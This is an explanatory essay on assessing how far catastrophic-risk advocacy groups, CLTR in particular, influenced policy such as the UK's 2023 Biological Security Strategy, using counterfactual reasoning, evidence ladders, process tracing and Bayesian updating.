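# Judging how much catastrophic-risk advocates changed government policy

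## Why credit for a policy change is hard to assign

Advocacy is organised effort to change government decisions through research, briefing, lobbying, campaigning or placing staff. Some advocacy groups work on global catastrophic risks, which could seriously harm human civilization worldwide, such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. These groups often report policy outcomes to their supporters, meaning changes in what a government decides or does, such as a new law or a rewritten strategy. Meetings, reports and press mentions don't count as policy outcomes. Donors rely on these groups' accounts when they choose whom to fund, and other groups copy the tactics that seem to have worked. Both are trusting that the advocacy caused the outcome, which outsiders can rarely check.

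In an invented example, a think tank publishes a paper in March recommending that the government review its national risk assessment, in which officials rank the emergencies the country might face. In July the government announces a review, and the think tank tells its donors that it secured the review.

Other things could also explain the announcement. Floods killed forty people in January, and the inquiry that followed criticised the assessment. Officials revise the assessment every few years and had tentatively scheduled a review before the paper came out. Two other organisations had asked for much the same thing, and the minister had been making speeches on the subject for a decade. The causation may even run partly the other way, if an official mentioned that a review was likely and the think tank timed its paper to match. The think tank may still have mattered, but the fact that the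 paper came out before the announcement fits all of these explanations about equally well.

### The groups and their funders

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, does work much like that of the invented one. It advises the UK government on extreme risks from AI and biology, and on how the state manages risk in general. In an account of its origins, CLTR blames official neglect of such risks on a habit of putting the urgent ahead of the important. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has published a profile, *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, that lists policy changes to which CLTR contributed. They include a defence AI strategy that names AI as a potential extreme risk, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and the extension of the National Security Risk Assessment's horizon from two years to five.

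Other groups make similar requests elsewhere. Global Shield, a newer organisation, presses for catastrophic-risk policy in the United States and Australia. The Federation of American Scientists, a long-established science policy group, backed a Senate bill to create an interagency task force on such risks in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge is mainly a research centre, but its donor appeal, *Support us*, claims influence on the papal encyclical on climate change. Much of what these groups want is administrative, such as a task force, a strategy or a longer planning horizon. Governments sometimes do these things without prompting, so it is hard to tell when advocates made the difference.

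A few funders recur. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended £4 million over three years for CLTR and offered to match up to £3 million more (Open Philanthropy, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*). It also recommended $2.32 million over two years for Global Shield (Open Philanthropy, *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*). Founders Pledge put $550,000 into Global Shield's launch, and its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists $1.67 million in grants to ten projects that year. AI safety has since drawn much larger sums for elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on US races in a single cycle.

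### What "credit" can mean

People who argue about credit are often arguing about different things. The weakest claim is contribution, meaning that the group was one cause of the outcome among others. In the invented case, the think tank contributed if the minister's adviser used its cost estimates to win over a reluctant finance ministry.

An attribution share is the fraction of the credit for an outcome that an evaluator gives to one contributor. The shares sum to 100%, so an evaluator might give the minister 50%, the officials 30% and the think tank 20%. Any split needs a rule for dividing credit, and different rules can produce different splits from the same facts.

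An advocate's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their work (the counterfactual). Evaluators often express this impact as the probability that the change would not otherwise have occurred. If a government had an 80% chance of announcing a risk review even without a think tank's paper, the think tank's counterfactual impact is 20%. The paper could also have affected the review's timing or content if, without it, the review would have started a year later or left out pandemics.

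An outcome is overdetermined when each of several causes was enough to bring it about. Suppose a paper and a flood inquiry would each have persuaded a minister to hold a review. The review would still have gone ahead if either had been missing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though there would have been no review if both had been missing. A group can therefore contribute to a policy change without having any counterfactual impact on it.

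In the opposite case, where only the think tank had a workable design and only this minister would have adopted it, each was indispensable and has a counterfactual impact of 100%. The two figures add up to 200%, so they cannot be shares of the credit. A funder that adds up the wins its grantees report separately can easily count the same review twice.

### Why the evidence is thin

Evaluators cannot observe what a government would have done if it had never received an advocate's paper. They can evaluate a job-training scheme by comparing thousands of people who took the course with thousands who did not, but a government overhauls its risk assessment only once in several years. Other countries are poor comparisons because they differ in so many other ways.

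Ministers and officials also make these decisions in private. They seldom write down who persuaded them, and some would rather not say. Advocates keep quiet too. Patton (2008) describes a coalition whose members feared that publicity about their successful campaign would provoke opposition, partly because working behind the scenes had helped them win. If that is common, the public record will be biased towards the groups that talk most about their work.

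A longer delay between a paper and a policy makes credit even harder to assign, because it leaves time for more rival causes. *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) explains that many foundations call advocacy "hard to measure" because change takes a long time and many players and outside events affect it.

Credit is hard to assign when allied groups make the same request. If several groups recommend a task force and the government creates one, the match between recommendation and policy does not show which of them was responsible. The 2026 US midterm elections provide an example. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, gives two campaign groups critical of the AI industry a joint record of eleven wins out of eleven, because every candidate they targeted lost. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year and most of the targets were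 Republicans, so, as Gage notes, the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Both groups also targeted one of the losers, Jon Husted, so the eleven wins represent only ten defeated candidates. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, is probably the most informative result, because a Democratic wave does not explain it, though local causes might.

Much of the public evidence for these wins comes from the groups themselves or from funders describing their own grants. CSER, for example, makes its claim about the encyclical on a page that asks for money. The claim may still be true, and insiders often know things that nobody else does. But a group has reason to publish such a claim whether its influence was decisive or slight, so the claim's appearance on a fundraising page is weak evidence of how much influence the group had.

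The last difficulty is specific to catastrophes, because they are so rare that going years without one is almost no evidence of whether a policy worked. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a new policy halves that chance. The probability of no disaster in twenty years is then about 98% without the policy and 99% with it. In practice, evaluators can only assess whether policy changed, and have to rely on argument to judge whether the change made people safer.

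### How officials describe outside influence

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) examined the question from the policymakers' side. Between late 2019 and 2020 they interviewed 16 people in roles involving AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and staff of civil society groups and companies.

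Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several expected reform only after a disaster. In late 2019, one government adviser recalled that the United States rethought homeland security only after September 11 and feared that it would rethink pandemic preparedness only after a similar shock. If they are right, a recent disaster is the first explanation other than advocacy to consider for almost any reform in this field.

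The interviewees nonetheless believed that individuals could make a difference. One, who works to influence legislators, described persuading a senior congressional staffer to change a small piece of language in a directive, which sent a significant sum to ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. The story is unusually good evidence of counterfactual impact because the change was specific and the member had no prior plan to make it, although it comes from the person who did the persuading.

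Other remarks suggest that the most important influence may leave no evidence. An interviewee with United Nations experience thought that outsiders rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, and that a passing conversation with someone who later allocates billions might matter most, "but I'll never know." Another said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a phrase closer to the leaders' own language. Advocates thus had good reason to drop their usual terms, and an evaluator who searches government documents for those terms could miss their influence.

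The political climate has changed since those interviews. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes US policymakers openly discussing artificial general intelligence and its dangers. Advocates may have contributed to this change, but so may public warnings from leading scientists and progress in AI.

Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their findings generalise. They found participants through trusted contacts and referrals, and people who have made a career of influencing policy have some motive to believe that it works. The interviews are good evidence that small, quiet interventions can succeed, but not of how often they do.

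### Trained judgment or structured method

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former Senate aide and foundation official, argued that the tools used to evaluate service programmes, such as controlled experiments and lists of best practices, are almost useless for politics. They compared two US campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both lasted years, built broad coalitions and brought in business allies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the cap-and-trade bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mostly luck. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time.

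The essay concludes that evaluation is a craft, closer to the work of an intelligence analyst who weighs partial and self-interested sources than to a scientific test. It advises funders to support a range of efforts, accept many failures, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. They should assess organisations rather than single campaigns, and check whether a policy lasts, since even the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone in later years. The essay also warns that people in the field are unreliable judges. Advocates have every incentive to overstate their own importance, and they judge their peers too harshly when competing with them for money and too generously when they are friends. In a field with so few large funders, a peer may well be both a competitor and a friend.

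Professional evaluators accepted part of this argument. In replies that the Stanford Social Innovation Review published in May 2011, David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation can rarely show precisely who made change happen, but said it can still help funders and advocates improve. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the essay overlooked a decade of new tools. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy pointed to studies that did much of what the essay recommended. These studies followed sets of organisations over five years and checked each advocate's role with policymakers, peers and the media. Schmitt and Teles answered that one such tool, a "logic model" linking activities to results, offered 43 components, and that choosing among them itself required judgment. They added that the new tools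 mostly tracked steps forward and took too little account of the opposition.

Expert judgment of a campaign's influence may be unreliable. *Assessing Advocacy*, by Huttner, Blau and Barkhorn, draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop sound intuition only where events are fairly regular and long practice lets them learn the patterns. Advocacy offers little of either, and catastrophic-risk advocacy offers even less. Huttner and colleagues propose scoring nine conditions for success, such as an open policy window and a powerful inside champion, from 1 to 5, with and without the campaign. A formula turns the scores into two likelihoods of success. They call the gap between the two the campaign's "contribution", though it is an estimate of counterfactual impact. For one campaign against oil shale leasing, the estimated likelihood of success was about one in five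 without the campaign and about one in two with it, a gap of 30 percentage points. Scoring makes people consider conditions they might have overlooked. But the campaign did its own scoring, and the article reports no test of whether campaigns rated at one in two win about half the time.

A structured evaluation method can also make the wrong measure look authoritative. Holley, Carr and King, writing for the Walton Family Foundation, defended the use of logic models and verifiable data. Their example was a report on teacher evaluation that the foundation had helped to fund. The US education secretary, Arne Duncan, cited the report in a speech, and they took this as clear and objective evidence of impact. For a later report, they counted media coverage and downloads. Citations, coverage and downloads are all verifiable, but none of them is a policy outcome. Duncan may have already held the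 same view and cited the report as a convenient illustration.

The disagreement has since softened. Gardner, Williams and Hoechstetter's *Amplifying Nonprofit Voices* describes a robust field of advocacy evaluation that has emerged over two decades, while Coe and Schlangen's *Looking Through the Right End of the Telescope* questions whether the field's emphasis on new tools serves advocates best. In *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail, Schmitt thought that the field had absorbed some of the essay's lessons. Teles said he was not "a complete measurement nihilist" and saw value in what organisations measure to improve their own work, but he worried about what happens once donors start to audit the same numbers.

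Teles also compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, spun every day. Preparation is the bullet, and a group without it will waste its opportunity, but the spin mostly decides when the opportunity comes. In the invented case, the think tank's paper would be the bullet and the flood would be the spin. The comparison is a good reason to distrust general lessons drawn from a single win, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining that win, since it has already happened and people remember some of it. One way to explain it is process tracing, which neither side raised in the 2011 exchange. This method tests rival explanations of a case by looking for evidence that would differ depending on which one is true.

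## Stating the claim and gathering the evidence

In June 2023 the British government published a new Biological Security Strategy, its plan for dealing with disease outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological attacks. CLTR had advised the officials drafting it. In its profile of CLTR, Founders Pledge says this advice got the group's recommendations into the strategy, and that the strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network."

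Both statements are hard to disprove because the first does not identify a recommendation, and the second could describe anything from a few useful introductions to real dependence. A testable claim specifies the decision, its date, who made it, the words that changed and how the advocate reached the decision-maker. In this case it might read: "Through written evidence in early 2022 and the meetings that followed, CLTR persuaded the Cabinet Office's biological security team to put a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council into the strategy of 12 June 2023." CLTR has not made the claim in those words, and it may be false. But an official could confirm or deny it, and a draft that predated CLTR's evidence and already included the council would refute it.

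Evaluators should settle the wording of a claim before they look at the evidence, because they tend to reinterpret a vague claim to fit what they find. If the council turns out to have been someone else's idea, they can take "CLTR influenced the strategy" to mean the implementation plan, and then the general tone. Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014), in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*, advise groups to define their intended outcomes at the start, and they treat describing what happened and explaining what caused it as separate tasks. They say the most basic monitoring system records what the group did, when, with whom and why, and what happened next. Such a record takes little effort to keep, and hindsight cannot distort it if the group writes it at the time.

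### A ladder of outcomes

A claim of influence should also specify how far the change went. The ladder below runs from a first meeting to a safer world.

| Rung | What has happened | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials meet the group or read its paper | They meet many groups and act on few requests |
| Mention | A minister or an official document refers to the risk or the proposal | The reference commits nobody to anything |
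| Commitment | A minister promises to act | The promise slips, or lapses when the government changes |
| Adopted text | The promise appears in a final strategy, law or treaty | No budget or staff come with it |
| Money and staff | A department pays for the work and assigns people to it | The money is not new, or the posts stay empty |
| Implementation | The new body, tool or rule is operating | It does the wrong job, or does the right one badly |
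| Lower risk | A catastrophe becomes less likely or less severe | A later government undoes the gain |

The losses between steps can add up quickly. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, only about 12% of the proposals that gained access would lower the risk.

The Biological Security Strategy has gone through most of these stages. In March 2021 the government committed to refreshing its 2018 strategy as part of the Integrated Review, a wider review of security and foreign policy. In the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), a summary of responses to a public call for evidence, officials promised to publish the new strategy that autumn. The government published the adopted text in June 2023, about eight months late.

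The funding is harder to judge. *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy*, the first reaction from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), described £1.5 billion a year as an investment accompanying the strategy. Later that week, *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023), written for CLTR and allied researchers, noted that it was unclear whether this money was newly allocated. If it was not, the strategy had brought in no extra money by that point.

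According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from that July, 14 departments and agencies were using the Biothreats Radar, an outbreak-tracking tool that ministers had promised in 2023. Officials had used it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. The government had also run Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Whether the country is safer is much less clear, because the same report describes biological threats as more significant and complex than in 2023. The overall risk may have risen even if the strategy kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

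Even if a group caused the 2023 text, it did not necessarily bring about the radar, because a different government took office in 2024 and made its own choices about what to fund. An evaluator who credits the group with the radar needs separate evidence about those later decisions.

### Wins that prevent a loss

Sometimes advocates succeed by blocking a policy, which leaves no visible change. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, discusses an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The fund was never created, and decisions moved to the international level, as the forum had wanted. The original case study judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought one could just as well call it highly influential, since it had achieved its aims.

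It helps to sort gains by what they do to the underlying problem. A palliative gain eases a harm but does not address its causes, as when a government buys emergency vaccine doses during an outbreak. A stabilizing gain preserves a threatened protection, as when advocates save a disease-monitoring programme from budget cuts. A transformative gain changes the rules or institutions that shape later decisions, as when a law creates a permanent biosecurity office with its own budget. These labels describe the kind of change, not its size, so saving a good monitoring network could easily prevent more harm than founding a weak new office.

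Stabilizing gains are easy to overlook because the world looks the same afterwards. They are also easy to invent, since a group can always say that a programme was about to close. An evaluator should ask for dated evidence that the threat was real, such as a finance ministry proposal, a draft budget with the programme missing, or a hostile amendment that had the votes to pass. Claims of transformation often come too early. A new advisory council that meets twice a year and changes no decisions is not transformative, even if it looks that way on paper.

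### What each kind of record can prove

Successive drafts are the best written evidence of what changed. If a passage first appears in the draft that followed a meeting with an advocacy group, in words close to the group's own, an evaluator knows what changed and roughly when. For bills, published amendments serve the same purpose and usually include a sponsor's name. Drafts seldom show why the drafter made the change or whether other groups had proposed the same wording.

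A consultation submission proves what a group asked for and when, but not that anyone read it. It is a useful check on the group's later account because it includes the requests that failed. Requests with distinctive names are easier to trace. An evaluator can search for a "Biosecurity Leadership Council", whereas a request for better coordination could have come from almost anyone.

Lobbying disclosures and official diaries mostly show who had access to policymakers. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register, and their filings list the client, the subject and the money involved, but seldom the wording they wanted. The European Union did not require lobbyists to register when Dür wrote, so its registers missed many of the people trying to influence it. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually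 with a few words on the purpose. These lists omit most meetings with the junior officials who do much of the drafting.

Freedom-of-information requests can uncover some of what those lists leave out, including emails, briefing notes and comments on drafts. But British officials can withhold material about how they formulated a policy if they judge that the public interest favours secrecy, and they have no records to release of conversations that nobody wrote down. Finding few documents is therefore weak evidence that a group had no influence. Dür warns that researchers who insist on documenting every link between lobbying and outcome will underestimate influence, because they assume that a link without a source did not exist.

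### Whose testimony to trust

Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the evaluator allows for what each witness stands to gain. In its guidance on evaluating policy organisations, Founders Pledge ranks testimony about a group's role highest when it comes from well-informed people with a reason to downplay that role, such as those at a rival organisation. Well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as officials or politicians who took part in the decision, rank second. Campaign partners and others who know the facts but have a reason to mislead rank third, and people who know less about the group's role rank last.

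The principle is sound, because a rival gives something up by admitting that the group mattered, but the examples need more care. Dür notes that rivals may inflate a group's influence to provoke a public backlash. Officials aren't always neutral either. One who values a think tank's free research has a reason to flatter it, and one who wants to appear independent has a reason to deny that any outsider mattered. Evaluators would do better to ask what each witness gains from a given answer than to rank witnesses by job.

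Honest witnesses make mistakes too. Dür warns that people in interviews forget, read what they now know back into the past, and turn unconnected events into a story. An official who has since heard CLTR praised for the strategy may remember its paper as a turning point. Interviewing people early helps, as does asking where an idea came from before naming any group. Emails from the time can then confirm or correct the answers.

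Shared funding is harder to correct for. If an evaluator asks Open Philanthropy's other grantees about CLTR, those grantees have little reason to criticize an ally or question their funder's judgment. They may also have heard the story of CLTR's success from one another, in which case five endorsements are little better evidence than one.

### The requests behind the 2023 strategy

The Biological Security Strategy shows how these problems combine. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018) already had the four aims that ministers kept in 2023: to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological risks. Ministers had also set up a cross-departmental board, which reported to the National Security Council through the Security Minister.

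A year later a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into biosecurity. Fifteen researchers and practitioners met in Oxford and narrowed 46 ideas to four recommendations, which they sent to the committee. Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues (2019), in *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, asked for a liaison between bioscientists and the security services, a Home Office minister responsible for research that could be misused, a Biosecurity Leadership Council, and a national centre for biosecurity and biosafety. The committee recommended a national centre in December 2020, but the government did not accept this. Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022), in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security*, recount that CLTR took up the idea again in its 2021 report, *Future Proof*. Hobson and colleagues, several of them at CSER,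 then proposed their own design for a national coordinating body.

Their submission was one of 61, representing 118 people and organisations, that the Cabinet Office received in early 2022. Another came from the Royal Society of Biology (2022), a professional body for bioscientists outside the catastrophic-risk field. Ministers published the final text as the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (UK Government, 2023). The table compares some of its contents with the earlier requests.

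| In the 2023 strategy | Who had asked for something similar | In the 2018 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A lead minister and formal governance | Rose and colleagues' organisations; Royal Society of Biology; 31% of respondents to the call for evidence | A cross-departmental board reporting through the Security Minister |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | Nelson and colleagues, by name; other respondents wanted more forums for outside expertise | A section on the role of industry and academia |
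| A national biosurveillance network | Nelson and colleagues, Royal Society of Biology and other respondents wanted better surveillance | Detection as one of the four aims |
| An implementation plan | CLTR; other respondents wanted clear goals and timelines | A section on implementation |
| A "One Health" approach, treating human, animal and environmental health together | Royal Society of Biology | Already central, according to the society |

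Rose and colleagues wrote that many of the commitments "reflect" their organisations' recommendations, and the table supports that modest wording. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because most of the requests were common. The 31% figure for a single accountable role or body understates support, because 54% of respondents skipped the question and about two-thirds of those who answered were in favour. A commentary from King's College London had also called for leadership across government.

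Some matches were not changes in policy. The Royal Society of Biology asked the government to keep and strengthen the One Health approach, and the government kept it. Whether that counts as a win depends on what the government would have done by default. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a study of interest groups in the EU, found that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether researchers account for the fallback position. For this strategy, the 2018 text is the natural starting point, though officials might have revised it considerably without outside advice.

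The council is the most promising lead for CLTR because its name is so specific. Nelson, who led the 2019 submission, was Head of Biosecurity Policy at CLTR by the time the strategy came out. A likelihood ratio could express how much more probable the name would be if officials had drawn on her submission than if they had not. That ratio is lower than it first appears, because Nelson and colleagues had modelled their proposal on an existing government body, the Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, and an official could have adapted the same name without reading the submission.

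The two councils also differ in purpose. Nelson and colleagues wanted a council that would map risks and serve as a central meeting point for everyone involved in UK biosecurity, with one chair from inside government and one from outside. Ministers described a forum for engaging with the life sciences and biotechnology industries and developing "pro-innovation" approaches to risk. If the idea did come from the 2019 submission, the government changed it substantially, and CLTR would share the credit with the Oxford group, whose members came from more than a dozen institutions.

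CLTR had access to the Cabinet Office, but it wasn't the only group that did. Rose and colleagues describe a series of roundtable discussions with the office's biological security team after the call for evidence. The Royal Society of Biology had sent the Cabinet Office a detailed note in January 2022, at the office's request and before the call opened. The society also complained that the 2018 strategy had ignored the loss of biodiversity, and the 2023 strategy mentions biodiversity several times. If a match between a request and the final text were enough to prove influence, the society could also claim to have influenced the strategy.

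After COVID-19, the government would probably have strengthened its biosecurity plans even if no advocates had written to it. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, opened the strategy with the pandemic, which had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and the text puts the eventual cost to the government at £376 billion. The government had also promised the refresh nearly a year before the call for evidence opened, so the 2022 submissions could have affected the contents of the new strategy but not the decision to write one.

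The assessment should also include the requests that did not succeed. The 2019 submission pointed out that Britain had no rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Four years later, Rose and colleagues were still urging the government to commit formally to pursuing such rules. They also asked for milestones for each of the strategy's 15 priority outcomes, so even the implementation plan met only part of their request.

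Names can also mislead in the other direction. By 2026 the government had announced £1.83 billion for a "Network of National Biosecurity Centres", which sounds like the national centre that Nelson, the committee and CLTR had requested. The money is for facilities at Weybridge, Porton Down and Harwell, but the committee had wanted a single cross-government centre of expertise. An evaluator who searched only for "national biosecurity centre" could record a long-delayed success that may have little to do with the original request.

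The public evidence makes it plausible that CLTR and its allies contributed to particular parts of the strategy, most likely the council. It does not show that the strategy "relied on" CLTR. The most useful additional evidence would be the drafts from 2022 and early 2023, along with an account from whoever first wrote the council into them.

### Three measures of influence

Dür reviews three measures of influence that political scientists use, and discussions of cases like this one often fail to distinguish them. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what a group wanted. Attributed influence records whom the groups themselves, their peers or outside experts consider influential. Process tracing follows the steps from a group's activity to the decision.

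The simplest form of preference attainment is the matching exercise in the table above. A better version takes account of the starting point. Schneider and Baltz, whose work Dür describes, studied 15 European legislative proposals by comparing each group's ideal position with a national ministry's first and final positions. In rough terms, the score is the first distance minus the second:

influence score = |group's ideal − first position| − |group's ideal − final position|

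Suppose a group wants 10 on a ten-point scale, and the ministry moves from 4 to 7. The distance shrinks from 6 to 3, so the group scores 3. A second group that wanted 7 from a ministry that started and finished at 7 has everything it asked for but scores zero. The score also doesn't show how much of the movement the first group caused. If a pandemic pushed the ministry all three points, the group still scores 3. Dür concludes that preference attainment is likely to overestimate influence, although it can pick up secret lobbying that other methods miss.

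Surveys of reputation are simple to run and can cover every channel of influence at once, but they measure perceived influence. Dür reports that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists working on European trade policy each complain about the other's influence. Experts may also repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful, or remember only the famous cases. When Founders Pledge or CLTR itself names CLTR as influential, that is attributed influence, even if the source is well placed to know.

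Process tracing comes closest to answering the causal question, but it needs records that few researchers can get, so Dür expects it to underestimate influence. It can also be done badly. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's well-known study of the role that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, played in the Single European Act. Cowles relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its activity. The public case for CLTR's influence on the biosecurity strategy rests on much the same three kinds of evidence, all of which could be present even if the government was already moving toward the same policies.

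Dür recommends combining methods so that their biases offset each other. In one existing approach, the researcher asks the group about its own influence, asks other key players the same question, and then traces the process independently. If the three answers conflict, there is no formula for choosing between them, so the researcher still has to judge the evidence for each.

### When critics overstate influence

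People outside the groups that fund or conduct advocacy also exaggerate its influence. In October 2023 Politico ran an article by Brendan Bordelon headlined "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". It reported that Open Philanthropy had funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was steering policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, possibly to the benefit of leading AI companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed that the fellowships promoted a particular policy agenda.

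The placements were real, and they matter because a fellow inside a Senate office has better access than almost any outside group and can shape a proposal so early that no lobbying ever becomes visible. But "took over" is a claim about what the placements achieved. To test it, a reporter would need to identify a bill or an order that a fellow changed and find out what the office had intended beforehand. An office might have sought out a fellow because it already worried about AI, in which case its views would partly explain why the fellow was there. Congress passed no law licensing advanced AI that year, which is evidence against a takeover but not against a quieter influence over what lawmakers discussed.

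Money is also weak evidence of influence. Dür describes a large American project that followed lobbying on 98 issues, in which a group's financial resources were a poor predictor of its success. Open Philanthropy's wealth made influence possible, but an evaluator would still need to show that influence occurred.

Both sides in the Politico dispute had reasons to slant their answers. The critics wanted to alarm readers, and the funder and the fellowship wanted to avoid looking like a hidden lobby. A funder would therefore be mistaken to cite such an article as independent proof of its own effectiveness because its claims came from hostile witnesses. Founders Pledge puts rivals at the top of its ranking of sources because they usually want to play down a group's influence, but these critics had good reason to exaggerate it.

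## Testing rival explanations with process tracing

An evaluator with a precise claim and a file of drafts, diaries and interviews still has to decide which explanation the evidence best supports. Process tracing is a way to do this for a single case, by working out what traces each explanation would have left. Political scientists have used the method for decades, according to *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*. The aid charity Oxfam was among the first to apply it to development campaigns.

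### The procedure

Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for reviewing the charity's own campaigns, has eight steps. The evaluator first reconstructs the campaign's theory of change, the chain of events by which it expected to get results. The evaluator then picks up to three outcomes with the people involved, records what the campaign did, and checks with outsiders how far each outcome happened.

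The evaluator then turns to causes, writing a "causal story" for each plausible explanation. Each story is a detailed sequence of events that could have produced the outcome, with notes on what evidence would strengthen or weaken it. The evaluator next collects the missing evidence and compares it with each story. The evaluator finishes with a written report and a score for each outcome, which combines how fully the outcome happened with whether the campaign's contribution was crucial, important, slight or absent. Oxfam accepts that the evidence may be too thin to decide.

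The invented think tank published its paper in March, and the government announced its review in July. The evaluator's list might look like this.

| Explanation | What the evaluator should find | What should be absent |
|---|---|---|
| The paper persuaded officials | Contact with officials between March and July; the paper's cost estimates in the minister's briefings | A firm decision to hold the review dated before March |
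| The floods forced a review | Briefings that cite the flood inquiry; orders to act soon after it reported | Months of refusals after the inquiry, ending when the paper arrived |
| Officials carried out a scheduled revision | A work plan from the year before, with staff and a date | A late scramble for money and people |
| Another group persuaded the minister | Earlier meetings with that group; its wording in the drafts | Drafts that side with the think tank wherever the two groups disagreed |

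*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025), a guide for World Bank evaluators, calls for more detail within each story. For every step, the evaluator should specify who acted, what they did, and why that led the next person to respond. In the invented case, the minister's adviser might have taken the cost estimates to the finance ministry because that ministry was blocking the review on grounds of cost. The guide advises concentrating on a few episodes in which someone had to overcome an obstacle, since tracing everything would take too long and bury the explanation in detail.

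An explanation with several steps is easy to overrate. The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015), a guide by Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle, treats the evidence for such an explanation as only as strong as the evidence for its weakest step. The explanation as a whole can be even less certain than that step. If an evaluator is 80% confident in each of three independent steps, the confidence that all three happened is only about 51%. But if one step didn't happen, that doesn't make a rival explanation right, because the advocate may have influenced the decision by another route.

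### Four tests

How much a piece of evidence can support or weaken an explanation depends on how likely the evaluator is to find it if the explanation is true, and on how hard it would be to account for if the explanation were false. Beach and Raimondo call evidence that is strong in the first respect "need to find" and evidence that is strong in the second "love to find". The combinations give four standard tests. Punton and Welle illustrate three of them with a health campaign in Ghana that Stedman-Bryce (2013) had evaluated for Oxfam in *Effectiveness Review*. In the campaign, a coalition of civil society groups argued that the country's national health insurance scheme was failing and pressed for free care for everyone.

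A straw-in-the-wind test uses evidence that cannot confirm an explanation and whose absence would not rule it out. For example, advocacy for free health care increased after the coalition published a report on the scheme. This makes it a little more plausible that the campaign strengthened the groups involved, but the increase could have had other causes, and the campaign could have strengthened the groups without it.

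In a hoop test, an explanation has to pass to stay under consideration, but passing doesn't prove it. If the campaign taught Ghanaian groups to work together on free health care, there should have been little joint work on the subject beforehand. The evaluation found little such work. If the groups had already been coordinating for years, the claim would have been seriously doubtful.

A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, though its absence does little to weaken the explanation. In its report, the coalition had accused the insurance authority of exaggerating how many people it covered. The authority dismissed the report at first, then changed how it counted members. At a meeting in Geneva, Ghana's delegation said that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". Punton and Welle note that governments rarely say such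 things, and warn evaluators against waiting for a statement like this.

A doubly decisive test supports one explanation and rules out the others. Suppose that whenever the ministry in the invented case decided to open a review, it recorded all its reasons that day. If it listed the think tank's paper as the only reason, the record would confirm the claim and rule out its rivals. If it listed only the floods, the record would refute the claim. Few ministries keep such records, so evaluators usually have to combine weaker evidence.

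### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four tests are points on a continuous scale, and Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an evaluator's confidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false.

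Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% probability that the think tank's work was needed for the review, so the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The evaluator then learns that an official sent the think tank a thank-you letter. The probability of such a letter is 0.9 if the work was needed and still 0.6 if it wasn't, because officials thank most people who help. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to about 0.64 and the probability to about 39%.

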